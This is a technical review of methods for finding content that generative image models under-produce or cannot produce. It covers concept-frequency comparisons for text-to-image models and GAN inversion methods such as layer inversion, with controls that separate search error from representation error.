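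Sampling error is a smaller concern for δ. If activations lie between 0 and 10, roughly the range that Bohacek and colleagues mention, a standard inequality limits the chance that sampling error shifts δ by more than 0.1. The chance is at most about 2 in 10 million for each concept, and less than 1% for even one of the 32,000 to shift that much. This calculation corrects the bound printed in the paper, which is too optimistic by a factor of two in the exponent. But the δ of a rare concept may stay close to 0.5 however precisely one measures it.

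### Concepts that four text-to-image models suppress

All four models suppress concepts more strongly than they exaggerate them. The distribution of δ has a longer and denser tail on the low side, most clearly for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and least clearly for Kandinsky. Suppressed concepts include bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents. Exaggerated ones include wooden backgrounds, palm trees and dark shadows under animals.

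All four models failed to produce solid white areas on documents, even when the caption mentioned them, while pans were missing only from Kandinsky's images. The δ scores of Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlate at 0.82 with those of Stable Diffusion 2.1, but at only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. These differences suggest that the training data cannot be the only cause of the gaps, since all four models were trained at least partly on LAION or collections derived from it.

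Concepts that are rare in photographs tend to have larger discrepancies than common ones. Bohacek and colleagues suggest that this rarity causes many of the gaps and that giving rare content more weight in training might help. They also compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version trained further on human preferences and found that the concepts in the second model's images were typically closer to those in the matching photographs.

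The models produced roughly the right number of pairs of concepts that occur together, but many of the specific pairs differed from those in the photographs. Covariances capture this kind of error, which a list of average activations misses.

To test individual findings, Bohacek and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o for 50 prompts about a suppressed concept, generated five images from each, and reviewed all the images by eye. Stable Diffusion 1.5 could draw bird feeders, but Kandinsky generally failed to, although it sometimes drew a holder or a string. Kandinsky could draw glossy DVD discs, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.5 sometimes drew the round hole but generally not the whole disc.

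These trials are stronger evidence than the original scores because every prompt concerned the missing object and a person checked the result. The wording of a few captions therefore probably didn't cause the shortage. However, the trials cover only two concepts, and 250 failures don't rule out success with another prompt or starting noise.

A close match between the two images in a pair can also be misleading. Bohacek and colleagues found that the pairs with the smallest differences included repeated layouts that the models seem to have copied from their training data. A concept may therefore appear in the right amount because the model reproduces a few stock images of it.

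### Labelling errors, unlisted content and incomplete captions

Labelling errors distort the comparison mainly when they affect real and generated images differently. A segmenter that misses half of all fences in both batches leaves the ratio between them unchanged. But segmenters learn from photographs, and generated objects may have odd shapes or textures that make them harder to recognise. If a segmenter correctly labels 90% of the area of people in photographs but only 60% in generated images, a generator that gives people the right area will appear to fall a third short.

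The noise floor does not include this kind of error, because it comes from comparing photographs only with other photographs. An analyst can check for the error by labelling a few hundred images from each batch by hand. If the generated images contain misshapen people that the segmenter failed to recognise, the generator is distorting people rather than omitting them.

A fixed list of classes can hide a gap. When Bau and colleagues inverted their church generator, some architectural styles disappeared from the reconstructions while the large-scale shape of the building remained. A segmenter that labels every style as "building" would miss this loss. The same problem arises in research on social bias. *RAIGen*, a study of rare attributes in text-to-image models, points out that methods with predefined categories such as gender and race rely on researchers already knowing which minorities to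 look for.

Sparse autoencoders reduce this problem but do not remove it. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses any concept that DINOv2 or the autoencoder represents poorly. Their autoencoder learned its concepts from ImageNet, so it may have no direction for things that appear in LAION but hardly ever in ImageNet. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that every sparse autoencoder builds in assumptions about how a network encodes concepts, and that these assumptions affect which concepts it can detect. Two autoencoders could therefore produce different lists of gaps for the same generator.

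Captions cause a different problem, which Bau and colleagues avoided because their GANs take no text. Suppose a photograph shows a red bicycle against a brick wall, and its caption reads "vintage red bicycle for sale". A model that draws the bicycle against a plain background has followed the caption. If this happens often enough, brick walls will seem suppressed even though the model can draw them. This is especially likely with LAION, because many of its captions are product descriptions and similar web text.

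Bohacek and colleagues found that vague or inaccurate captions explained some of the largest differences between paired images. According to an unofficial summary of the later conference version, a vision-language model reviewed 200 such cases and judged about 56% to be real failures with clear captions. *Seeing Isn't Believing* tests vision-language models as judges and finds that they are unreliable and sometimes miss content that contradicts the input image, so the 56% figure is uncertain.

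One remedy is to compute a concept's score only from captions that mention it. Bohacek and colleagues do something similar in their trials with bird feeders and DVD discs. But even a clear prompt may not elicit everything a model can produce. In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh describe steering, which changes a model's internal activations during generation, as a way to reach concepts that prompts may not. They study what happens when concepts are scarce in the training data or missing from its captions.

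### Counting in models with private weights

Counting needs only a generator's images, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are private. An outside analyst can request 10,000 images through the ordinary interface and run them through a segmenter or a sparse autoencoder. Generating the images takes most of the compute. Bohacek and colleagues needed about 20 GPU-hours for each model.

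The comparison also needs real photographs. Companies often keep their training data secret, so the analyst must choose a substitute collection, and the result depends on that choice. If the substitute contains more bird feeders than the training data did, the model may appear to under-produce them even if it generates them as often as they appeared in its training data. Some services also rewrite prompts or block certain content, so the counts describe the whole service and not just the image generator.

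To find out whether some input would produce the missing content, an analyst usually needs access to the generator's weights.

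## Finding the generator's closest match to a real photograph

An analyst who has the generator's weights can search for the code z that minimises ℓ(G(z), x), the loss between the generator's output and a chosen photograph x. The weights stay fixed during the search.

A perfect generator could reproduce essentially every photograph. Pividori, Grinblat and Uzal (2019) prove this in *Exploiting GAN Internal Capacity for High-Quality Reconstruction of Natural Images*. Generated images always fall within the generator's range, so if photographs have exactly the same distribution, the probability that a photograph falls outside that range is zero. Real generators are imperfect, so the search nearly always ends with some mismatch. The loss ℓ determines which imperfect match counts as the closest.

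### Pixel losses and perceptual losses

The simplest loss averages the absolute or squared differences between corresponding pixels in the two images, regardless of what the pixels depict. Suppose part of a photograph shows a fence as alternating black and white stripes, with values 0 and 1. If the generator draws the same fence shifted by one stripe, the squared error is 1 at every pixel. A flat grey patch with value 0.5 has an error of only 0.25, so the search will favor the grey patch over the shifted fence.

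Pixel losses also weight content by its area. If a person covers only 1% of a photograph, a code that leaves the person out but matches the sky slightly better can have a lower loss than one that includes the person.

A perceptual loss compares features, which are the outputs of an intermediate layer in a network trained to classify photographs. These features change little when an edge moves slightly but a lot when a texture disappears, so the loss is lower for the shifted fence than for the grey patch. However, the features are less sensitive to exact colour and position, and they may omit details the classifier didn't need to tell its classes apart.

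Most inversion methods add a pixel loss and a feature loss together. Zhu and colleagues combined pixels with features from AlexNet, an early image classifier, and Bau and colleagues combined them with features from VGG. *Transforming and Projecting Images into Class-conditional Generative Networks* (Huh, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adds the average pixel difference to ten times the LPIPS distance, a feature distance calibrated on human judgements of how different two images look.

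Creswell and Bharath object to using another network's features when the aim is to understand the generator, because the result then depends partly on what that other network has learned. They used a pixel loss instead, which worked for handwritten characters. But when Pividori and colleagues used squared pixel error alone on BigGAN, the search often got stuck and could not recover the codes of images that BigGAN itself had made. It could recover them after they added features from Inception-v3.

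A perceptual loss may be necessary for large generators. It can steer the search away from an image that contains the missing object, which makes the generator look worse than it is. It cannot overstate what the generator can produce, because every candidate image still comes from G.

The loss can also give some parts of the picture more weight than others. Huh and colleagues gave full weight to the pixels in a box around the main object and a weight of 0.3 to the rest. An analyst checking whether a generator leaves people out could draw the box around the person in the photograph, so that a closer match in the sky would compensate less for a missing person.

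An object's position can also make errors misleading. Huh and colleagues ran an object detector on real and generated images and found that BigGAN places objects near the centre even more often than ImageNet's photographers do. A photograph of a dog near the edge may therefore be hard to match even if the generator draws dogs well. To address this, their search also adjusts the position, size and brightness of the generated image before comparing it with the photograph. If the dog appears after this adjustment, the mismatch came from where the generator places dogs.

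### Gradient search, encoders and combinations of the two

The most direct way to invert a generator is gradient search on z. The search starts from a random z, generates an image and computes the loss. Backpropagation then gives the gradient, which measures how the loss would change with a small change in each number in z. The search moves z slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process until the loss stops falling. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the generator, and each photograph requires its own search.

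This procedure can stop at a poor match even when a perfect one exists. Many networks contain ReLUs, units that output max(0, a) for an input a. If the generator is a single ReLU, G(z) = max(0, z), and the target value is 1, then the code z = 1 matches the target exactly. But at z = −1 the output is 0, and it stays 0 under any small change in z, so the gradient is zero and a search that starts there never moves.

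Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019) prove in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* that finding the code behind a given output is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network whose code consists only of +1s and −1s, so no known method solves every case efficiently. They also tested gradient descent on random two-layer networks with codes not limited to those two values. It recovered the code every time for short codes and never for codes of 60 or more numbers. Their alternative worked backwards through the network, solving a linear program for each layer, and succeeded every time until the code reached 109 numbers.

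The theory behind this alternative assumes random weights and layers that grow steadily wider. Xia and colleagues point out that trained generators often do not meet these conditions. Still, the experiment shows that splitting a hard search by layer can make it manageable.

Restarting the search from many random codes reduces the risk of a poor match but multiplies the computation. Another option is covariance matrix adaptation, or CMA, which uses no gradients. CMA draws a batch of codes from a bell-shaped distribution, scores the image each code produces, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the codes that scored best. Because it compares codes that are far apart, it is less likely to get stuck at a poor match, but it is slow to refine a good one. Huh and colleagues got better results with BasinCMA, which alternates between CMA and gradient steps.

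A second approach trains an encoder, a network that takes an image and predicts its code. For each training photograph, Zhu and colleagues had the encoder predict a code and the fixed generator turn that code into an image, then adjusted the encoder to bring the image closer to the photograph. Training takes time, but afterwards each new photograph needs only one pass through the encoder. The encoder often beat gradient search. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the encoder using the same weights for similar photographs, so that training on one helps with the others.

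Encoders can mislead a diagnosis because their own errors can look like gaps in the generator. For example, an encoder that has not learned to handle people may predict a code for an empty churchyard when the photograph shows people there. Pividori and colleagues avoided encoders partly for this reason. According to Xia and colleagues, encoders are generally fast but lose detail, while searches reconstruct images better but need much more computation.

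The third approach combines the two by using the encoder's output as a first guess and improving it with gradient search. Errors in the encoder then matter less, though a bad first guess can still lead the search to a poor match.

### Why the 15-layer generator was harder

These methods worked on DCGAN, a generator with five layers. Bau and colleagues tried all three on a Progressive GAN with 15 layers, trained on churches, and none gave satisfactory reconstructions, even of images the generator had made. They attribute this to the number of layers, which makes the loss so uneven that searches over z soon get trapped.

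A gradient has to pass through every layer between the image and z, and each layer can shrink or distort it. If each layer shrinks the effect of some change in z by 30%, 17% of the effect remains after 5 layers but only 0.5% after 15. With 15 layers, the search receives almost no information about that change, even if it would improve the match.

Depth may not fully explain why direct search fails on churches. Pividori and colleagues used gradient search without an encoder to recover 1,000 images generated by BigGAN, which is also a deep network, to within what they call an insignificant error. They also report equivalent results for a Progressive GAN trained on celebrity faces. The faces in that dataset are aligned and vary less than churches do, which may have made the search easier, and the choice of features in the loss may also have helped. Direct search can therefore work on some deep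 generators, but an analyst can't assume that a search that worked on one will work on another.

### Layer inversion

To make the problem easier, Bau and colleagues invert only part of the generator. They divide it into early layers g₁, …, gₙ and a remainder G_f, which contains all the later layers:

G(z) = G_f(gₙ(…g₂(g₁(z))…)).

The early layers turn z into an intermediate representation r, and G_f turns r into an image. Layer inversion searches over r instead of z:

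r* = arg min over r of ℓ(G_f(r), x).

The reconstruction is x′ = G_f(r*).

This substitution is useful because G_f can produce every image that G can. For any code z, let r = gₙ(…g₁(z)…). Then G_f(r) is the same image as G(z). The range of G therefore lies inside the range of G_f:

range(G) ⊂ range(G_f).

If no r makes G_f produce a certain image, then no z makes G produce it either. For approximate matches, the lowest loss over all r is never higher than the lowest loss over all z, so if G_f can match a photograph only badly, G matches it at least as badly.

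G_f may be able to draw things that the whole generator cannot, because it can be given inputs that the earlier layers never produce. A Progressive GAN starts from a code of 512 numbers, but its fourth layer outputs 32,768 numbers (512 channels on an 8-by-8 grid), and most combinations of those 32,768 numbers do not arise from any code.

The full procedure is as follows:

1. Split the generator into g₁, …, gₙ and G_f. This leaves fewer layers between the image and the numbers that the search adjusts.

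2. Train a small inverse network for each part. For a layer g with input a and output b = g(a), the inverse network e tries to recover a from b. Generate images from random codes, record a and b each time, and adjust e to minimise L_L + 0.01 × L_R, where

   L_L = average of ‖a − e(b)‖₁

   L_R = average of ‖b − g(e(b))‖₁

   and ‖·‖₁ is the L1 distance, based on absolute differences. The left loss L_L measures how well e recovers the layer's input. The right loss L_R measures how well the recovered input reproduces the layer's output. The weight of 0.01 gives priority to recovering the input.

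3. Chain the small networks into one encoder for the whole generator, with e_f as the inverse of G_f:

   E*(x) = e₁(e₂(…eₙ(e_f(x))…)).

Training the whole chain together then produces the final encoder E. In step 2 each small network learned from exact representations, but in the chain it receives the imperfect output of another network. Joint training lets the networks adapt to each other's errors.

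4. Compute a first guess for the photograph, z₀ = E(x), and the representation that it leads to, r₀ = gₙ(…g₁(z₀)…). The search then begins from an image that the generator can certainly produce.

5. Search for small changes δ₁, …, δₙ to the outputs of the early layers. With these changes, the representation is

   r = δₙ + gₙ(…δ₂ + g₂(δ₁ + g₁(z₀))…),

   and the search minimises

   ℓ(x, G_f(r)) + λ_reg × (‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖²), with λ_reg = 1.

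   The first term improves the match to the photograph. The second keeps r close to representations that the early layers produce in normal use.

6. Feed the best representation r* into G_f to obtain the reconstruction x′.

The right loss in step 2 matters when a layer discards information. Suppose a layer sets negative numbers to zero. The inputs −1 and −2 then both give 0, so no inverse network can recover the original input from the output. The left loss penalises the network for returning −1 when the input was −2, even though both give 0. The right loss does not, because it penalises only answers that would change the layer's output.

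Steps 2 and 3 train the encoder only on generated images. This provides unlimited examples with known answers, but photographs may contain things that don't appear in those images. Xia and colleagues consider training on generated images alone insufficient to make an encoder accurate. But in layer inversion the encoder only has to provide a reasonable starting point, because step 5 compares the result directly with the photograph.

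Changing the earlier layers in step 5, as well as r, also affects which reconstructions have a low penalty. The term δₙ alone could turn r₀ into any other representation. But a small δ₁ passes through all the later layers and can change many numbers in r together, in combinations that the generator has learned. The penalty for this depends only on the size of δ₁, not on the larger change it causes in r. The search therefore favours changes that resemble what the generator would do on its own.

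The penalty also limits how far the search can move from its first guess. When every δ is zero, the quantity in step 5 equals the first guess's loss, ℓ(x, G(z₀)). Any improvement must bring the total below that value, so with λ_reg = 1 the sum of the squared sizes of the changes cannot exceed that loss. If drawing a small person requires a large change to r but improves the loss only slightly, the search will leave the person out even though G_f could draw one. The containment argument does not cover this case, because it assumes a search over every possible r. An analyst can check for it by repeating the search with a smaller λ_reg. The right λ_reg depends on the scales of the loss and the activations, so the value of 1 that suits one setup may not suit another generator.

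### Where to split the generator

A later split makes the search easier but the result less informative. Pividori and colleagues argue from containment that moving the split from any layer to a later one never shrinks the set of images the remaining layers can produce. At the output, r is the image, so every photograph has a perfect match and nothing appears to be missing.

Splitting the generator even at an early layer can hide much of what it fails to produce. Pividori and colleagues split BigGAN right after its first layer, which in such generators typically outputs 10 to 100 times as many numbers as z contains. They first searched over z, then added a displacement to the first layer's output, with a penalty on its size. The search over z alone gave images related to the photographs but clearly different from them. With the displacement, reconstruction errors were about as low for photographs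 as for generated images.

They conclude that later layers can often represent content that no code z produces. If so, layer inversion will miss some of what a generator fails to produce. An object that is missing even from a layer inversion is then stronger evidence that the generator can't produce it, because the search covered more images than users can generate by choosing z.

Bau and colleagues compared representations at the fourth layer, and people still disappeared from their reconstructions of churches. BigGAN was trained on 1,000 image classes, so its later layers may produce a wider range of things than those of a generator trained only on churches. The two studies also used different penalties, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the generators.

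### Six methods compared on generated images

Bau and colleagues compared six ways of inverting the church generator, using 100 images that the generator had made from known codes z. For each method, they measured the correlation between the true and recovered values of z, of the fourth layer's output and of the pixels.

| Method | What the search adjusts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Gradient search | z, from a random start | Inaccurate code and image |
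| (b) Encoder trained all at once | Nothing | Marginally better than (a), still poor |
| (c) Encoder (b), then gradient search | z | Slightly better again, far from satisfactory |
| (d) Encoder trained layer by layer | Nothing | Better than (a) to (c); 95.5% correlation at layer 4 |
| (e) Encoder (d), then gradient search | z | Marginally better than (d); code still inaccurate |
| (f) Encoder (d), then layer inversion | δ₁, …, δₙ | Nearly perfect, with accuracy above 99% |

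The design separates the contributions of the two main ideas. Methods (b) and (d) use encoders with the same architecture and number of parameters, so (d)'s advantage must come from training layer by layer. Methods (e) and (f) start from the same guess, so the large difference between them comes from searching over the layers instead of over z.

A 95.5% correlation leaves about 9% of the variance unexplained (1 − 0.955²), and the images from method (d) still differed noticeably from their targets. At 99%, the unexplained share falls to about 2%. The layer-4 correlation was high even though the recovered codes were inaccurate, perhaps because fairly different codes can lead to similar representations. An inaccurate code doesn't matter for finding missing objects as long as the image is right.

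Correlation does not change if a reconstruction has uniformly lower contrast than its target, and it can stay high when a small object is wrong because it averages over all pixels. Comparing the generated images with their reconstructions, which Bau and colleagues show side by side, is therefore a useful check on the correlation scores.

Methods (d) and (e) remain useful despite their lower accuracy, because their images come from the complete generator. Bau and colleagues suggest using them to show what G can do, while method (f) indicates what it cannot. Take a photograph of a church with a person in front:

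- If the person appears with method (e), the generator can produce a person in that scene.
- If the person is missing even with method (f), this is evidence that the generator cannot, provided the search worked.
- If the person appears with (f) but not with (e), the question stays open. The search over z may have failed, or the person may require a representation that no code produces.

### Generators that also take a class

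A class-conditional generator takes a class c as well as a code z, so the image is G(z, c). To invert such a generator, an analyst has to recover both inputs.

Using the wrong class can make the search fail, because the same parts of the network may draw different things for different classes. Liu and colleagues found this in their GAN, which takes one of 100 clusters as its class. Some units that drew people in one cluster drew trees in another. In a layer of 1,024 units, 663 changed what they drew across the 20 clusters tested, compared with 562 in a GAN trained with human labels. If the search uses the wrong cluster, people may be missing from the match because the units that would have drawn them are drawing trees.

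Gradient search cannot easily choose the class, because classes are discrete. One solution is to predict the class and keep it fixed throughout the search. *Spatially-Adaptive Multilayer Selection for GAN Inversion and Editing* (2022) does this for a version of BigGAN, using a pretrained ResNet-50 classifier.

Huh and colleagues also start from a classifier's prediction, but they refine it during the search. BigGAN converts each class into a vector of 128 numbers, which can be changed gradually. Adjusting this vector together with z gives closer matches, but the search may end at a vector between two classes, which no choice of class could produce. To keep z within the range used for sampling, Huh and colleagues limit each of its numbers to between −2 and 2, although larger values would fit better.

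Liu and colleagues cannot use a standard classifier, because their clusters do not correspond to its classes. They train their own encoder, following the layer-by-layer method of Bau and colleagues for the last seven layers and then training the whole encoder together. It has a shared part F, which turns an image into features, and two outputs, one for z and one for the cluster. Its training loss adds four errors:

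- the difference between the predicted and true z
- the difference between the original image and the one generated from the predicted z
- the difference between the predicted and true intermediate representations
- the classification error for the cluster.

For the second of these, the generator receives the true cluster instead of the predicted one. Liu and colleagues found that this gave better inversions. A likely reason is that a wrong cluster would change the whole image and so hide how good the predicted z was.

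To reconstruct a photograph x, they take the cluster that the encoder rates most likely, start from the predicted z, and adjust z to minimise

L_rec(z, c) = ‖G(z, c) − x‖₁ + λ_f ‖F(G(z, c)) − F(x)‖², with λ_f = 0.0005.

The first term compares pixels, and the second compares features from the encoder's seventh layer. The loss therefore needs no classifier trained on other data, which partly answers Creswell and Bharath's objection to using features from such a classifier. But the encoder was trained only on generated images. If the generator rarely produces people, the encoder may not have learned to represent them well, and leaving a person out of the reconstruction may hardly change the second term.

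This search adjusts z rather than an intermediate layer, so the generator can produce every reconstruction. According to Liu and colleagues, it faithfully reconstructs generated images, although the same kind of search failed on the church generator. They do not report a correlation like the one for layer inversion, so the accuracy of the two methods is hard to compare.

The chosen cluster may still be wrong, particularly for a photograph with several subjects. An analyst can repeat the search with the few most likely clusters and keep the best result. Because there are only 100 clusters, the analyst can even try all of them for a small number of photographs.

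### Access to weights and gradients

Gradient search requires the generator's weights and working code, because backpropagation must pass through every layer. Layer inversion also requires reading an intermediate layer's output, changing it and running the rest of the network. It doesn't need the training data, since its encoder learns from generated images, but the analyst still needs suitable photographs to invert.

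Some methods need less access to the generator. With CMA, an analyst only has to submit codes and score the resulting images. An analyst can also train an encoder to predict z from generated images without access to the generator's weights. Both methods still require control over z. A service that accepts only a seed, the number that starts its random number generator, is not enough, because changing the seed replaces the whole code rather than adjusting it gradually.

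Inverting one image at a time can be unreliable when the generator uses batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using their mean and standard deviation. Some networks compute these statistics from the images they are currently processing, and a single image gives meaningless values. Creswell and Bharath recommend inverting a large mixed batch of images together, so that the statistics stay close to those of the dataset and each image's loss affects essentially only its own code.

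## Checking whether the generator or the search failed

When a person is missing from a reconstruction, either the generator has no matching image with the person in it or the search failed to find one. The final loss mixes these two causes. If ẑ is the code that the search found, then

ℓ(G(ẑ), x) = min over z of ℓ(G(z), x) + [ℓ(G(ẑ), x) − min over z of ℓ(G(z), x)].

The first term is the representation error, the distance from the photograph to the nearest image in the generator's range. The part in square brackets is the search error, which is never negative. An analyst can compute only the left-hand side. A final loss of 0.30 might be all representation error, or 0.05 representation error and 0.25 search error. The final loss is therefore only an upper limit on the representation error.

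### An early estimate of representation error

Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, tried to find out whether the generator or the search caused more of the error. They reconstructed images from a small number of measurements, each a weighted sum of all the pixels, by searching for the code whose generated image best fit the measurements. This adds a third source of error, because the measurements may not contain enough information about the image.

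They tested two small generators. One drew MNIST digits from codes of 20 numbers, and the other drew 64-by-64 celebrity faces, learned from the CelebA dataset, from codes of 100 numbers. They removed one source of error at a time:

1. They used generated images as targets, which makes the representation error zero. The reconstructions were almost perfect even with few measurements, so the other two errors had to be small.
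2. They gave the search every pixel of real test images, which makes the measurement error zero. The average squared error per pixel was 0.005 for digits and 0.020 for faces.

With limited measurements, the error was about 0.009 for digits and 0.028 for faces. More than half of that error remained when the search had complete information, and Bora and colleagues concluded that representation error was the largest part. Pixel values range from 0 to 1 for digits and from −1 to 1 for faces, so the remaining error is typically about 7% of the pixel range for both.

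However, the second step measures representation error and search error together. Bora and colleagues attribute all of it to representation error by assuming that the search works as well on real images as on generated ones. They state this assumption but do not test it.

Some of the 0.005 error for digits may also come from the search's penalty on large codes. The search minimised the squared error plus 0.1 × ‖z‖². A typical code has ‖z‖² of about 20, which adds 2 to the loss, while the total squared error for a digit is only about 3.9 (0.005 × 784). The search may therefore have ended at a smaller code with a worse match. For faces, the penalty was too small to matter.

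### Inverting the generator's own images

A generator can exactly reproduce any image it generated, so any error left after inverting such an image comes from the search. Results vary so much between generators that an analyst needs to repeat this control for each one.

Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, ran the same search on StyleGAN and its successor, StyleGAN2. For images StyleGAN had generated, the search often found reasonably close matches that differed mainly in the background. For images StyleGAN2 had generated, the matches were almost perfect. StyleGAN2 was trained so that equal steps in the latent space change the image by similar amounts, which makes searching easier. Its matches for training photographs still differed clearly from the originals. Because the search recovers StyleGAN2's own images more reliably, a missing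 background object is better evidence of a gap in StyleGAN2 than in StyleGAN.

Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, measured the median squared error for several generators:

| Generator | Trained on | Own images | Held-out photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | Faces | 0.0037 | 0.0504 |
| Progressive GAN | Faces | 0.0178 | 0.0339 |
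| DCGAN | Towers | 0.0149 | 0.0807 |
| DCGAN | Bedrooms | 0.0703 | 0.0710 |

For the DCGAN trained on faces, the error for photographs is 14 times the error for generated images, so it is too large to be explained by a search error of the size seen on generated images. For the DCGAN trained on bedrooms, the two errors are almost equal. If the bedroom figure is right, the search failed on the generator's own images, and we can't learn anything about the generator from the error for photographs. But the figure may be a mistake, because Webster and colleagues also write that DCGAN could recover its own images of scenes. They found no exact match for any image generated by a Progressive GAN trained on bedrooms, and they left that network out of their analysis.

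Randomly generated images are a poor test of whether the search can recover rare content. Bau and colleagues used 100 generated churches as a control. If a generator draws a clearly visible person in 1 of every 200 images, there is a 61% chance that 100 random images contain no people. The control would then show only that the search can recover common content such as stone and sky. An analyst can improve the control by generating a much larger batch, using a segmenter to pick out the images with the most people, and inverting those. If the people are missing from the reconstructions, the search is at fault, because the generator drew them in the original images.

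### Restarting from several points

Running the search again from other random codes can reveal search error on photographs too. If one start gives a loss of 0.30 and another gives 0.20, the first search had an error of at least 0.10.

Webster and colleagues counted a reconstruction as plausible if its squared error was below 0.1. For a GAN they call MESCH, a single search met this standard for 68% of training photographs, 67% of test photographs and 67% of generated images. With ten restarts per image, the rates rose to 98%, 99% and 96%. Someone who ran only one search might therefore have blamed the generator for failing to reproduce nearly a third of the photographs, when most of those failures came from the search.

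Ten starts still failed to recover the remaining 4% of generated images. If every start had an independent 67% chance of success on every image, all ten would fail on only about 1 image in 65,000, so some images must be hard to recover from almost any starting point. Ten searches that all leave out a person are therefore weaker evidence that the generator can't produce that person than ten independent failures would be.

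Changing the loss is also worth trying. Webster and colleagues found that using VGG features did not improve on a plain pixel loss and sometimes made the results worse, but Pividori and colleagues needed a feature loss to invert BigGAN.

The search can also compare only part of the picture. When Webster and colleagues limited the loss to the area around one eye, searches from different starting points gave matching results more often than when it covered the whole face. Limiting the loss to the area around a missing person would mean the search no longer had to match the sky and walls as well.

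### Comparing training photographs with held-out ones

A generator may reproduce photographs it was trained on better than new ones. Webster and colleagues looked for this by inverting both kinds and comparing the errors. They measured the gap as

(median held-out error − median training error) / median held-out error.

They also used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which gives the probability p that two samples from the same distribution would differ at least as much as these did. They treated a gap above 10%, or p below 0.01, as a sign of memorisation.

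Besides GANs, they tested two methods that explicitly train a network to reproduce its training images. Generative Latent Optimization (GLO) pairs each training image with a fixed random code and trains the generator to turn the code into the image. AEGAN combines an autoencoder with a discriminator. For AEGAN, they used the encoder's own code instead of running a search. These are the results for faces:

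| Method | Training images | Gap | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 26,000 | 1.8% | 0.94 |
| MESCH | 26,000 | 0.7% | 0.46 |
| Progressive GAN | 26,000 | 2.2% | 0.22 |
| GLO | 128 | 97% | Below 10⁻¹⁸ |
| GLO | 1,024 | 76% | Below 10⁻¹⁸ |
| GLO | 8,192 | 17.5% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| GLO | 26,000 | 3.7% | 0.21 |
| AEGAN | 8,192 | 16.1% | 3 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| AEGAN | 26,000 | 1.9% | 0.13 |

Webster and colleagues write that GLO and AEGAN almost stop memorising at 8,192 images. The memorisation signal is much weaker at that size than for smaller sets, but it still passes both their thresholds and disappears only at 26,000 images.

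They found no memorisation in the pure GANs. But they could not train good GANs on very small datasets, and at 26,000 images even GLO shows no sign of memorisation. The results therefore do not establish whether GANs would memorise a small dataset.

Comparing reconstructions of training and held-out photographs tests whether a person is missing from a reconstruction because the photograph was new to the generator. If people vanish equally often from both, the generator failed to reproduce even scenes it had learned from. Bau and colleagues show both kinds of reconstruction for their church and bedroom generators, but they do not measure the difference.

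Equal errors do not rule out a failed search, because a poor search affects both groups alike. The bedroom DCGAN has a gap of only 0.5%, but its error on images it generated is just as high. Analysts should therefore check the search on generated images before interpreting this comparison.

### Bracketing the representation error

Searching over z and searching over an intermediate layer give limits on either side of the answer. Write e(G) for the representation error of the whole generator and e(G_f) for that of its later layers alone. The later layers can produce everything the whole generator can, so

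e(G_f) ≤ e(G) ≤ loss of any image found from an allowed z.

The upper limit is certain, because the analyst has an actual image from the generator. The lower limit is less certain, because layer inversion may miss the best r. Suppose full inversion reaches a loss of 0.40 and layer inversion reaches 0.25. If 0.25 is the lowest loss the later layers can reach, e(G) lies between 0.25 and 0.40. But if a better search over r would have reached 0.10, e(G) could be as low as 0.10. Both searches must use the same ℓ, and the comparison must leave out any penalties.

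### Does success on generated images carry over to photographs?

Bau and colleagues reason that because layer inversion reproduces generated images with above 99% accuracy, a large difference between a photograph and its reconstruction is unlikely to come from a failed search. They conclude that the generator cannot render the photograph.

The control shows that the search works on images the generator can produce, which are easier to match. For a new generated image, the encoder's starting guess is already close and needs only a small correction. For a photograph of people in front of a church, the guess may contain no people, because the encoder was trained only on generated images. The penalty then discourages the large change needed to add them, so the people could be missing partly because of where the search started.

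This argument also affects how to interpret the object counts. The classes that vanish from the reconstructions are ones that the generator under-produces in its samples. We would expect this agreement whether the generator cannot produce those classes or the encoder, having been trained on those samples, is worst at inverting them. The counts still show that the generator under-produces people, because they do not depend on inversion, but it is less certain that the generator *cannot* produce them.

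*In-Domain GAN Inversion for Real Image Editing* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence that encoders trained on generated images do badly on photographs. It compares two StyleGAN encoders, using 500 images for each StyleGAN model. The encoder trained on generated images had a squared error of 0.507 on faces and 0.455 on towers, while the paper's own encoder, trained on real photographs, had errors of 0.062 and 0.071. But the encoders differed in more than their training data. The first learned to predict codes, while the second learned to reproduce images, with help from VGG features and a discriminator. Bau and colleagues' encoder learned layer by layer, so it might do better than the first one.

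A later search can correct much of a bad starting guess, but not always all of it. Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019), in *Image2StyleGAN*, searched a StyleGAN trained on faces for matches to 25 images of faces, cats, dogs, cars and paintings. Compared with random starts, starting from the code of the average face lowered the final loss by 12% for faces, but raised it by 9% for dogs and 10% for cars. A start typical of the training data can therefore help with familiar content and hinder unfamiliar content. These differences are modest and come from only a few images per class.

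The large gaps for photographs in StyleGAN2 and in the DCGAN trained on faces appeared in searches that did not start from an encoder, so an encoder's blind spots cannot explain them. These results make it more plausible that much of the church generator's gap is also real, although they concern different networks and do not show which objects each one lacks.

Several further checks could separate the generator's limits from the effects of the starting point:

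- **Weaken the penalty.** Repeat the search with λ_reg at 0.1, 0.01 and 0. If the person stays missing, the penalty is probably not responsible. If the person appears, the result is ambiguous, because the search may have used a representation that the early layers never produce.
- **Change the start.** Begin from random codes, from an encoder trained on photographs, and from the codes of generated images that contain people. The last option places the search near the missing content.
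- **Hide a class from the encoder.** Choose something that the generator draws well, such as trees, and train the encoder only on generated images without trees. Then invert generated images that contain them. A perfect match exists for each one, so if trees disappear, the start and penalty can erase content that the generator is able to draw.
- **Remove a class from the generator's training data.** Train one generator on all the church photographs and another on only those without cars, then invert photographs of cars with both. The method should report a gap only for the second generator, provided the first draws cars well.

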